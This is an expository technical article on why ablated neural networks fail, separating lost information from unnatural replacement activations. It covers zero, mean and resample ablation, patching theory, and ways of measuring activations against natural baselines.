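# Lost information or unnatural activations: diagnosing why an ablated neural network fails

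## Why a failing network does not by itself show lost information

Ablation is a method for finding out what a part of a neural network does. Researchers switch the part off and see what the network can no longer do. Biologists have long used a similar method, destroying a small piece of an animal's brain tissue and looking for the ability it has lost. A neural network turns its input into an answer by computing a long series of numbers, called activations, and researchers can use software to overwrite any of them in the middle of a run. If performance then falls, they usually conclude that the overwritten part carried information needed for the task.

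An ablation replaces some of a network's activations with other values, even if only zeros, and everything later in the network computes with those new values. Performance can therefore fall because the network has lost information it needed or because the new values disrupt later computation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that researchers who use such interventions assume the altered states are realistic for the network, often without testing that assumption.

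### Inside a transformer

Most of the work concerns transformers, the design behind practically all large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model on which much ablation research still runs, uses 768 numbers per token. From there on each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, give the arithmetic of one layer, here slightly simplified:

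x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

The h terms are attention heads, which move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, uses them to average vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the stream. The m term is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on one position at a time and computes m(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons. A nonlinear function φ then acts on each neuron, for instance by setting negative values to zero, and W₂ brings the result back to the stream's size. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block, for a total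 of 156 components.

Since each component only adds to the stream, switching one off looks clean. García-Carrasco and colleagues observe that writing zeros amounts to removing the component, and writing its average amounts to replacing it with a constant. That is true of the sum. It is less true of what later components receive, because each block reads a normalised copy of the stream. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while the Llama models use RMSNorm. For a vector x of d numbers:

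LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / √(s² + ε) + βᵢ, where μ = (1/d) Σⱼ xⱼ and s² = (1/d) Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ)²

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ xᵢ / √((1/d) Σⱼ xⱼ² + ε)

Here γ and β are learned constants and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both formulas divide by the size of the vector (LayerNorm after subtracting the average), so changing one coordinate rescales all the others. For example, if the stream is just four numbers, (10, 1, 1, 1), with γ = 1 and ε ignored, its root mean square is about 5.07, and under RMSNorm the next block receives roughly (1.97, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20). Setting the 10 to zero lowers the root mean square to 0.87, and the next block receives (0, 1.15, 1.15, 1.15). The three unablated numbers are now almost six times as large. Yet if the 10 was there for every input, removing it lost no information. Real models contain such values, and zeroing as few as four of them can ruin a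 large language model.

### What goes in place of a component

Let A(x) be the activation of component A on input x. To ablate A, an experimenter runs the network normally up to A, replaces A(x) with another value a, and runs the rest of the network from the altered state. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the ablation *total* when a is independent of x and *partial* when a may still depend on x. The common replacement values differ considerably in what they remove.

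| Ablation | Value written | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the whole contribution, constant part included | nothing |
| Mean | average of A over a reference set of inputs | whatever varies with the input | the constant part |
| Resample | A(x′) for a random other input x′ | whatever is specific to x | a real activation, which describes x′ |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a matched, altered version of x | the altered detail | everything that x and π(x) share |
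| Gaussian noise | A(x) plus random noise | fine detail, and more of it as the noise grows | a blurred copy of the original |
| Optimal | the constant that gives the lowest average loss | whatever is specific to x | the constant that suits the later layers best |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits an activation into an average and a deviation, A(x) = μ + δ(x). Mean ablation removes only δ(x). Zero ablation also removes μ, which is the same for every input and so carries no information about the particular input. How much removing μ matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or above in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are very close to zero. The correlation was 0.541 in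 GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero.

Counterfactual ablation is the most selective method. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question, while using those from the Italian version of the sentence changes the language and keeps the landmark. However, someone has to construct a good partner for every input, which is simple for short templates but may be impossible for an open-ended task.

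Gaussian noise has gone out of favour as a way to corrupt prompts. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the subject of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, either by adding noise or by swapping in a similar subject. They then restored activations in the MLP blocks to see which ones brought the answer back. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was barely visible when they swapped subjects.

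Whichever of these choices a researcher makes, the code can ablate more than the intended head. GPT-2 concatenates the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplies them by a shared matrix, which mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed one head's slice after this mixing, which removed part of every head's output. The measured effects were almost uncorrelated with those from the correct procedure (r = 0.057), and the two procedures shared none of their five most important heads.

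### Deletion and spoofing

The standard measure of damage is the ablation loss gap Δ, which is the ablated model's loss minus the intact model's loss, averaged over inputs. Li and Janson measure loss against the intact model's own predictions, so the intact model's loss is zero and Δ is the average distance between the network's predictions with and without the component. Other researchers measure loss against the correct answers, in which case Δ can be negative, because a model sometimes does better at a particular task with a component removed. Accuracy is a cruder measure. GPT-2 small scored 0% on the arithmetic questions in Huang's experiments, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there.

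Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can raise Δ. *Deletion* is the damage from losing information about x that later components would have used. *Spoofing* is the damage from what the new value adds. The replacement can make the network treat x as some other input x′, or it can conflict with what the untouched components still carry, so that the network treats x in a way it never treated any training input. In the second case, training never shaped the network's behaviour, so later activations may become incoherent.

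Their example is a classifier with two inputs and two labels that relies on A alone to tell the inputs apart. If A's information is deleted, a sensible classifier should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Replacing A with its value from the other input removes exactly the same information about x, but it makes the classifier certain of the wrong label, so the loss is infinite.

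Setting a neuron to zero can also add evidence for the wrong answer, although a zero looks like the absence of a message. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, study neurons whose activation differs between a true statement and a matched false one. They put every replacement value on a single scale, where the neuron's value on the current statement is +1, its value on the opposite statement is −1, and the neutral midpoint is 0. The data, not the experimenter, determine where zero, mean and resample ablation land on this scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero during the true statement puts it at −2, further towards "false" than the false statement itself. During the false statement, the same zero lands at +2 and strengthens the evidence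 for the correct answer. An experimenter could therefore see a collapse when testing only true statements but an improvement when testing only false ones.

Spoofing caused by conflict is harder to observe directly, but Zhang and Nanda report a likely case. One head in the first layer of GPT-2 small normally helps the model notice that a name has occurred twice. When they added noise to the second occurrence, the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared, and by most measures the head appeared to harm performance. They call the evidence tentative.

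Li and Janson distinguish spoofing from being off-distribution, that is, from activations the network would rarely or never produce by itself, and they have a point. One can nearly work out a neuron's value from the others in its layer, so almost any ablation produces a combination that never occurs naturally. Many of these combinations are harmless, because later layers respond to the new value as they would have to the old. Conversely, a full set of activations from x′ is natural but still makes the network respond to the wrong input. An unnatural activation is therefore a reason to suspect that it caused the failure, but one still has to show that it did.

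### The missing premise

A drop in performance after a component is overwritten shows that the component carried needed information only if the overwriting did harm solely by removing information. The performance gap Δ cannot establish this, because it is a single number that does not separate the effects of deletion and spoofing. Li and Janson estimated these effects separately for a task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, overwriting with the optimal constant produced only 11.1% of the gap that overwriting with zeros did.

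The inference also depends on the ablation having removed the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this for a common procedure. Researchers train a probe (a simple classifier that predicts some variable from the activations), delete the direction the probe uses, and measure the change in the model's accuracy. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the deletion reduced accuracy by close to a third. Yet a new probe, trained on the ablated activations, recovered the nesting depth perfectly. The layer held the information in more than one place, and the deletion had damaged only one copy. The drop in accuracy shows that the model was sensitive to the deleted direction, but not that it needed the variable, because the variable was still there.

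A small drop in performance is no more reliable as evidence that little information was lost. Ahmad and colleagues describe how other components can partly compensate for an ablated one, making a very important component look unimportant.

Circuit discovery depends directly on these measurements. A circuit is a small set of components that is supposed to produce a given behaviour, and researchers usually choose or check those components by ablating them. If spoofing makes up most of Δ, this method selects components whose replacement is disruptive, which may not be the ones that produce the behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed circuits for six tasks in five models. With one discovery method, zeroing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the circuits of other tasks; with another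 method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, which may be necessary for every task, but general disruption from zeroing would produce much the same result.

The same doubt applies to claims that a capability depends on particular components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 41%, and a measure of general ability by 1%. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6%. This is good evidence that the five selected heads are special in some way. Replacing their outputs with means instead of zeros lowered the score by about 36%. However, this adds little independent confirmation if the average outputs of these heads are as close to zero as the averages in the Llama model of the grammar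 study, because the two ablations would then be nearly the same experiment.

In other studies, the result depended on the replacement values. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation of five "reasoning" heads lowered a model's score on a mathematics test from about 60 to about 50, and mean ablation of five heads from the base model's circuit had about the same effect. The researchers used zeros for the main experiments and interpreted large drops only as evidence of what happens when heads are completely removed. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tried three ablation methods on the same neurons and found the largest drop with counterfactual values. It describes these values as "actively misleading", so the larger drop did not show that the neurons carried more information.

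### Natural relative to what

An activation is natural or unnatural only relative to a reference set, and no reference set is neutral. Mean ablation removes different information depending on whether the average is taken over web text or over sentences about two people in a shop. The shop average still carries whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, which the web-text average mostly lacks. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that results hold only for the prompts that produced them. For example, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in "… is the leader of" finds the components that handle the person but misses those that register that the answer is a country.

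The reference set can also be too broad. Grant and colleagues define natural activations separately for each class of input, so a vector that is ordinary for class B counts as divergent when the experimenter meant to produce one for class A. Position also matters, because the stream at the first token of a text can look quite different from the stream at the fiftieth. For mean ablation, *Thinking Sparks!* recommends reference inputs that match in token position and template, but notes that open-ended mathematics problems have no obvious match because they vary in length, content and stage of reasoning.

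Researchers can easily get even the layer wrong when comparing activations. Jiang notes that for GPT-NeoX, a common family of transformers, the standard option for saving the residual stream returns the vectors from before each block, then a final one from after the last normalisation. A researcher who ablates the output of the last block and compares it with that final saved vector is comparing a raw stream with a normalised one, and the two would differ even without the ablation.

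## How a replacement value leaves the natural distribution

A component produces a vector for every input, so its natural activations form a cloud of points. An ablation replaces one of these points with one the experimenter chooses. Simple geometry shows that the usual replacement values often lie where no natural activations occur.

### Zeros, averages and length

Zero is an arbitrary value to the model, as Li and Subramani remark, rather than a resting state. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for ablated layers, describes zero as typically out of distribution unless training involved randomly switching off layers. Zero is less unnatural for single numbers. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) examined the individual numbers that heads compute before their output matrix and found that most varied roughly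 symmetrically around zero. A minority did not, including one neuron in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, whose distribution had two peaks, neither of them at zero.

The mean is no better for a neuron whose activations have two peaks. If the peaks were at 2 and 6, for example, and equally common, the mean would be 4, which the neuron rarely takes. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore propose "peak ablation", which replaces the activation with the neuron's most common value.

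For a whole vector, the mean is also too short. Write each activation as x = μ + δ, where μ is the mean and δ is the deviation, which averages to zero. Then

E‖x‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ·E[δ] + E‖δ‖² = ‖μ‖² + tr Σ

The middle term vanishes, and tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, so ‖μ‖² is smaller than the average squared length unless the activation never varies. If ‖μ‖² is 20% of that average, the mean has √0.2, or about 45%, of the typical (root-mean-square) length, because averaging cancels the rest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of two equally long vectors pointing in opposite directions, whose mean has length zero.

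The same two quantities determine how far each ablation moves an activation. Resampling replaces x with an independent x′, and the average squared distance between them is 2 tr Σ, twice the value for mean ablation. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, therefore expect resampling to move an activation about √2 times as far as mean ablation does. The table shows two cases, both with a typical length of 10.

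| Replacement | Typical distance moved | If ‖μ‖² = 20 and tr Σ = 80 | If ‖μ‖² = 90 and tr Σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | √(‖μ‖² + tr Σ) | length 0, moved 10 | length 0, moved 10 |
| Mean | √(tr Σ) | length 4.5, moved 8.9 | length 9.5, moved 3.2 |
| Resample | √(2 tr Σ) | length 10, moved 12.6 | length 10, moved 4.5 |

Some real activations resemble the right-hand case. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic groups, compared 169 residual-stream vectors and found that their mean had 95% of their typical length. Little cancels when vectors from such a narrow set of inputs are averaged. Replacing these vectors with zero would move them much further than any of the other methods would, whereas in the left-hand case zero moves the activation less than resampling does. No ranking of the methods by distance therefore holds in every case.

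Length matters because natural vectors tend to have similar lengths. In probability theory, high-dimensional vectors concentrate in a thin shell when their coordinates vary roughly normally, and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) confirms this pattern in eighteen language models. A mean with 45% of the typical length lies deep inside that shell, far from the natural vectors. A mean with 95% of the typical length can also be far from them. If distances from the mean concentrate as well, almost every natural vector in the right-hand case lies about 3.2 from the mean, and the centre of the cloud is empty.

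It is less clear how much the shorter length affects the network. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect concepts in hidden states. The classifiers did about as well with only a vector's direction as with the whole vector, and close to chance with only its length. The normalisation before each block also removes the overall length, so a residual stream overwritten with a short mean reaches the next block at the usual size. But that block then adds an output of roughly ordinary size to a stream with 45% of its usual length, so the output is about 2.2 times as large relative to the stream as it would normally be.

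Ablating one head changes the residual stream far less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that ablating a head in the last layer can shorten the residual stream vector by around 5%. Replacing the head's output with zeros generally changed the length the most.

### The case for resampling

Resampling avoids these problems because it takes each replacement value from the network's activations on a real input. Kousar and Zia trace its popularity to causal scrubbing, a method that tests an explanation of a network by swapping in activations from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Its advocates have several objections to using zeros or means as replacement values.

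One objection to replacing an activation with its mean or with zero is that the replacement can be unlike any value the component normally produces. For example, if a component's activation consists of two numbers, and its values across many inputs lie along a curved band when plotted, both the mean and zero can fall outside that band. The network was not trained to handle either value.

The resulting behaviour can then distort the score in either direction. Suppose a network gives larger estimates of some quantity whenever one component is at its mean, even though that component is irrelevant to the data at hand. Mean ablation then increases the error on examples where the network already guesses too high, which makes the component look useful, and reduces the error where the network guesses too low, which makes it look harmful. Randomly drawn values do not all shift the estimate in the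 same direction. *The Hydra Effect* describes mean ablation as inserting the average activation, and resample ablation as averaging the effects of many activations.

The last objection is that zeros and means remove variation the network relies on. Suppose a network with three modules was trained with modules randomly switched off. It normally uses the first two, but when the second is off, it uses the third instead. Zeroing the second module then barely reduces performance, so the module looks unused even though the network uses it in every ordinary run. Resampling the second module doesn't make the network switch to the third, so performance falls.

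This objection is weaker than it looks, because the resampled module's output now carries information about a different input. That false information may cause the fall in performance (Li and Janson call this spoofing). The network can work without the module, as zeroing shows, but it still uses the module's output, as resampling shows. Both results are correct because the methods test different things, and neither method is defective.

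*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) ran into this problem when it overwrote the heads outside a small circuit in a model that learns labels from examples in its prompt. When the labels were ordinary words, resampling left the correct answer's lead 0.5 to 0.9 nats (units of log-probability) smaller than mean ablation did, because the overwritten heads carried evidence about the answer and half the time their replacement values came from a prompt with the opposite answer. When the labels were arbitrary symbols, those heads carried no such evidence, and resampling reduced the lead no more than mean ablation did. An early version of the control mistakenly inserted the opposite rule for word labels, because it took its values from the next prompt in the file, which contained the same sentences with the labels exchanged.

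*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) groups means with resampling rather than with zeros, because means and resampling keep a model closer to its usual activations than zeros or noise do. The mean does best by distance in both columns of the table, but a point can be close to many natural activations and still be unlike any of them.

### Natural separately, unnatural together

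A resampled value comes from a real input, but the activations around it come from a different one. Resampling a component therefore preserves its *marginal* distribution, meaning the values it takes on its own, but can produce combinations of activations outside the *joint* distribution, meaning the combinations in which the values of several components naturally occur.

The problem is older than transformers. A common way to estimate how much a predictive model relies on an input variable is to shuffle that variable between cases and measure how much worse the predictions get. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that this forces the model to extrapolate when the variables depend on each other, and so tends to exaggerate the importance of correlated ones. For example, shuffling weights among people can produce two-metre adults who weigh 35 kilograms. One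 can instead draw each new weight from people of the same height. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that this preserves the joint distribution but changes what is being measured. The new weight still carries the information that height gives about weight, so this replacement removes less information than shuffling does.

Grant and colleagues show how easily patching produces such mismatches. Suppose the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius r, with coordinates measured from its centre. A patch could combine the first coordinate of the rightmost point, (r, 0), with the second coordinate of the top point, (0, r). The result, (r, r), is r√2 from the centre and well outside the disc, though both of its coordinates are natural. This pair is the worst case. If the natural points fill the disc evenly, about 9.5% of random patches land outside it. If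 the natural points lie only on the disc's edge, practically every random patch lands inside or outside that edge, because each edge point's first coordinate determines the size of its second.

A theorem by Grant and colleagues extends this point to any number of dimensions. A set is closed under patching if exchanging any coordinates between any two of its points always gives another point in the set. They prove that a non-empty set is closed under patching exactly when it is the product of its coordinate ranges, meaning that it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. A set with every combination contains all the patched ones. Conversely, if a set is closed under patching, any combination (t₁, …, t_d) of values that occur separately in it can be built by patching. Some point in the set has t₁ as its first coordinate, and we can patch in t₂ from a point that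 has it, then t₃, and so on, without leaving the set. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

The same proof works with whole components in place of coordinates. Arbitrary swaps between components therefore always stay within the natural set only if no component's output restricts what another can produce, which is unlikely in a network whose later components read the earlier ones. But the theorem shows only that *some* swap leaves the natural set. It doesn't show how often swaps leave it, how far they go, or how they affect the network. Those have to be measured, as Grant and colleagues also did for three common interventions.

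A component's mean activation can be extreme for a particular prompt, even if it is ordinary for the component overall. Ahmad and colleagues use a scale on which a unit's value is +1 on the current prompt and −1 on its matched opposite. Suppose a hypothetical neuron's activation is 2.1 on a true statement and 1.9 on the matched false one, and its mean over all statements is 1.5. Mean ablation during the true statement then puts the neuron at −5, so it can overshoot just as zero ablation can. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues examined two heads that help the model supply the right name in a sentence. For both heads, the median value after mean ablation was almost exactly the neutral 0, but the value fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 8% of prompt pairs with one head and 40% with the other.

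### Ablating many components at once

Circuit researchers often ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, which can mean more than a hundred components. This can create thousands of mismatched pairs, in which the two components' outputs come from different inputs. GPT-2 small has 156 components, which form 12,090 pairs. Resampling one component mismatches 155 of them. Resampling 78 components from a single other input mismatches 6,084, and resampling each of the 78 from an input of its own mismatches 9,087. Resampling all 156 from the same other input mismatches none, since all the outputs then come from that input (only the original token embedding is out of place). The count is a crude guide because many pairs hardly depend on each other, but it shows why half-replaced networks are in a particularly odd state.

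Means become less natural for a related reason. On any given input, many neurons are close to their means, but they are never all close to their means on the same input. Setting them all to their means therefore puts the activations in the empty centre of the cloud again.

Pochinkov and colleagues overwrote a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, whose next-word accuracy was 60% beforehand. Accuracy fell to 51% with peak values, 50% with means, 48% with zeros, and 18% to 27% with resampled values. Two of the three sources of resampled values were gibberish (random characters and random tokens), which may be a poor test of resampling. However, the third source, text written by another language model, gave the lowest accuracy.

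Heavier damage from joint ablation need not come from unnatural activations, though. Kousar and Zia studied MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention with another type of layer. In the smallest model, mean-ablating all six attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, about seven times the sum of the six separate drops. They then kept each block's own output and added a disturbance of the same size as the ablation. They shuffled its coordinates the same way in every block of a stage, so the disturbances still reinforced each other as before. Accuracy fell by only 7.8 points. Kousar and Zia conclude that most of the joint damage comes from lost content, with the blocks compensating for each other when only one is missing. The result is good evidence that the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the damage, but it is weaker evidence against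 unnaturalness, because six blocks all fixed at their means are a different unnatural state from six noisy blocks.

Replacing many components does not always do harm. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced every attention head in three sizes of the Pythia language model with an average that depended only on the tokens involved. This left the loss on real text unchanged early in training but raised it later, once the models had learned to use context.

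### A patch that switches on a silent unit

Grant and colleagues built a small network in which one can follow an unnatural activation all the way to the output. It receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and computes three hidden units, where ReLU sets negative values to zero:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "class A" if the score u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations.

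The intervention is meant to turn class B into class A by adding the mean of A minus the mean of B to the activations of class B. The mean of A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the mean of B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the intervention adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Natural A (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
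| Natural B (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, patched (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Mean of A (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First A, h₃ set to zero (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | A |
| Second A, h₃ set to zero (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | A |

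Both answers flip to A, but the two patched activations get there by different routes. The first reaches A only through u₃, a unit that is silent for every natural activation of either class. Grant and colleagues call such a route a *hidden pathway*. The second reaches A through u₁, as the first natural member of A does. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would think the patch had found the network's normal way of recognising class A in both cases.

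Grant and colleagues add that moving the patched activations to the nearest point between the two natural members of A undoes the flip, which they take as confirmation that the departure from the natural activations caused it. This is less convincing given the network's own numbers, because both patched activations move to the mean of A, which the network assigns to class B. That point, between the two natural activations, is also unnatural.

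This intervention is a patch, which adds evidence for a class, whereas an ablation is supposed to remove evidence. In both cases, an unnatural activation can switch on units that are normally silent or fail to switch on units that are normally active. The last three rows of the table, which Grant and colleagues do not discuss, show both effects for ablation. Overwriting every class A activation with the mean of class A removes only the difference between the two versions of A, which the network does not need to identify the class. Yet accuracy on class A falls from 100% to zero, because each version of A crosses a different threshold and their mean crosses neither.

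Zeroing h₃ removes no information, because h₃ is 1 for every natural input. But h₃ keeps u₃ off, so zeroing it turns u₃ on for both members of A. All four answers remain correct, so the ablation would look harmless. Mean ablation would replace h₃ with 1 and change nothing.

### Harmless, harmful and dormant departures

An activation can also be bizarre without consequence. In the same network, add (2, 0, 5, −3) to any activation. The additions cancel in all three hidden units, so the network computes exactly what it did before, and it would do so if the added vector were a thousand times longer. Such vectors form the *null-space* of the weight matrix W, the set of v for which Wv = 0. Grant and colleagues generalise the idea to any later computation ψ and any set X of activations:

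N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

They call this the *behavioural null-space*. It covers cases that the matrix version misses. For instance, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 5 to 0.1 makes no difference, even if 0.1 never naturally occurs beside the other activations. In a transformer, changing a vector along a direction that the next matrix ignores can still affect the output, because normalisation rescales the whole vector according to its length.

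Harmful departures change the behaviour through a pathway the network does not normally use. Grant and colleagues give a second example, in which the decision depends on the sign of y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ and h₂ are equal on every natural input, so they always cancel. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1. Replacing only h₂ with its value from the donor activation (3, 3, −1, −1) changes y to −1, which is also the donor's natural answer. On natural inputs h₂ has no net influence, but this match suggests that it carries the decision. Replacing h₁ and h₂ together leaves y at 1, so the larger ablation does less damage. Grant and colleagues think such an exact balance is unlikely in real models.

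A *dormant* change is harmless in the contexts a researcher tests but harmful in others. To build one, Grant and colleagues give the ReLU network three outputs. Class A gets u₁ + u₂ + ½u₃, class B always gets 0.25, and a new class C gets u₃ + c − 1, where c is a number supplied by the context. The highest output wins, with ties going to the earlier class. No natural activation is classified as C unless c exceeds 1.25, but the first patched activation is classified as C once c exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested only values of c up to 0.75 would see a successful patch. Zeroing the uninformative h₃ causes the same problem, since the first member of A is then classified as C once c exceeds 0.75. Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues concede is infeasible.

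Whether a departure counts as harmful also depends on the claim being tested. A vector in the behavioural null-space cannot affect claims about the output of ψ, but it can invalidate claims about the steps inside ψ, and a researcher may add one on purpose to check that it has no effect. In ablation, an engineer who wants to delete a head to save computation will run the network with the zeros in place, so the measurement should include any damage from unnatural activations. For a researcher asking whether the head carried needed information, the same damage is a measurement error. Grant and colleagues argue that no list of harmless departures can hold for every claim, and they have no general procedure for classifying departures.

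*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, automates the distinction between harmless and pernicious changes. It fits a normal distribution to each component's natural activations and flags a patched activation that lies more than 2 units from the mean, using a distance that accounts for variances and correlations. A flagged activation counts as harmless if the patch has less than 10% of the original effect, and as pernicious otherwise. Dormant changes would therefore pass as harmless, while ablating an important component could count as pernicious just because the component matters. The threshold is also odd for long vectors. If a vector of 64 numbers follows a normal distribution, a typical natural activation lies about √64 = 8 units from the mean and gets flagged. The mean itself has a distance of zero and is not flagged, even though natural activations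 rarely lie near it.

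## Measuring the replaced activation against a natural baseline

Distances for natural activations vary with the model, the layer and the length of the vector, so no threshold fixed in advance, such as the 2 units in reward-lens, can separate natural activations from unnatural ones. Researchers can find the normal range only by measuring natural activations in the same way as the ablated ones.

### Two natural samples

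The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the unmodified model on ordinary inputs and save its activations at the place to be ablated, from the same layer and the same kind of token position.
2. Split them into a reference sample and a held-out sample. Split by document, because neighbouring tokens in one text have similar activations.
3. Compute all means, covariances and neighbours from the reference sample alone, and use them to score both the held-out and the ablated activations.
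4. For each ablated activation, report the percentage of held-out activations with a lower score.

Both ends of this percentile scale matter. An activation above the 99th percentile is unusually far from the others, and one below the 1st may lie in the empty centre of the cloud of activations, as a mean activation often does.

The held-out sample is necessary because the activations used to estimate a mean and covariance are typically closer to that mean than new activations are. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 normally distributed activations of 768 numbers each. Measured against their own mean and covariance, these activations have a typical Mahalanobis distance (defined below) of about 28. New activations from the same model have a typical distance of about 58. Without a held-out sample, the researcher would use 28 as the baseline, and an ablation that changed nothing would seem to double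 the distance.

The natural samples must also match the experiment's inputs. Kousar and Zia repeated their comparison of mean ablation with a same-sized disturbance on images 384 pixels wide, although the model had been trained on images 224 pixels wide. With means computed at 384 pixels, ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points more than the disturbance did. With the 224-pixel means, the difference disappeared. The wrong means had pushed both the ablation and the disturbance off-distribution, which hid the effect of the lost content.

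For many activations, a researcher can report how many exceed a chosen percentile of the natural values. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) counts an activation as out of distribution if its distance exceeds the 95th percentile of natural distances, a limit that 5% of natural activations also exceed. *The Halt Vector* (2026), which compares ways of training a steering effect into a model, uses the 99th percentile of the base model's variation, so the natural rate is 1%. One version of the trained model exceeded this limit on 4.0% of tokens, and the others exceeded it on at most 1.1%.

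A raw distance means little without a natural baseline. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports distances for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned features. It uses the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two samples. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the distance between reconstructed and natural activations was 1.99, about nine times the distance of 0.22 between two natural samples. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, two natural samples were 2.60 apart, so a distance of 1.99 would be unremarkable in that model.

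A resampled component's output will look typical under any measure applied to that component alone. To find a mismatch between it and the other components, a researcher has to measure something they jointly determine, such as the residual stream after the ablation or several outputs joined into one vector.

### Nine measures

In the table, v is the activation under test, x is the activation it replaced, and x₁ to xₙ are the reference activations, each with d coordinates. The reference activations have mean μ, standard deviation sⱼ in coordinate j, and covariance matrix S. The table gives computation as the approximate number of multiplications per tested activation, except for the earth mover's distance, which compares two whole samples of m activations.

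| Measure | Formula | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | ‖v‖ / ‖x‖ | d | changes of direction |
| Cosine similarity | v·x / (‖v‖ ‖x‖) | d | changes of length, and most other changes if all activations share a large mean |
| Per-coordinate z-scores | (vⱼ − μⱼ) / sⱼ | d | unusual combinations of ordinary values |
| Mahalanobis distance | √((v − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − μ)) | d², after inverting S once (d³) | gaps and bends in the cloud |
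| Nearest-neighbour distance | minᵢ ‖v − xᵢ‖ | nd | whether the move is in a direction that normally varies |
| Local PCA residual | minᵢ ‖(I − Pᵢ)(v − xᵢ)‖ | nd for each dimension of the local planes, after fitting n planes | moves along a local plane, even beyond the data |
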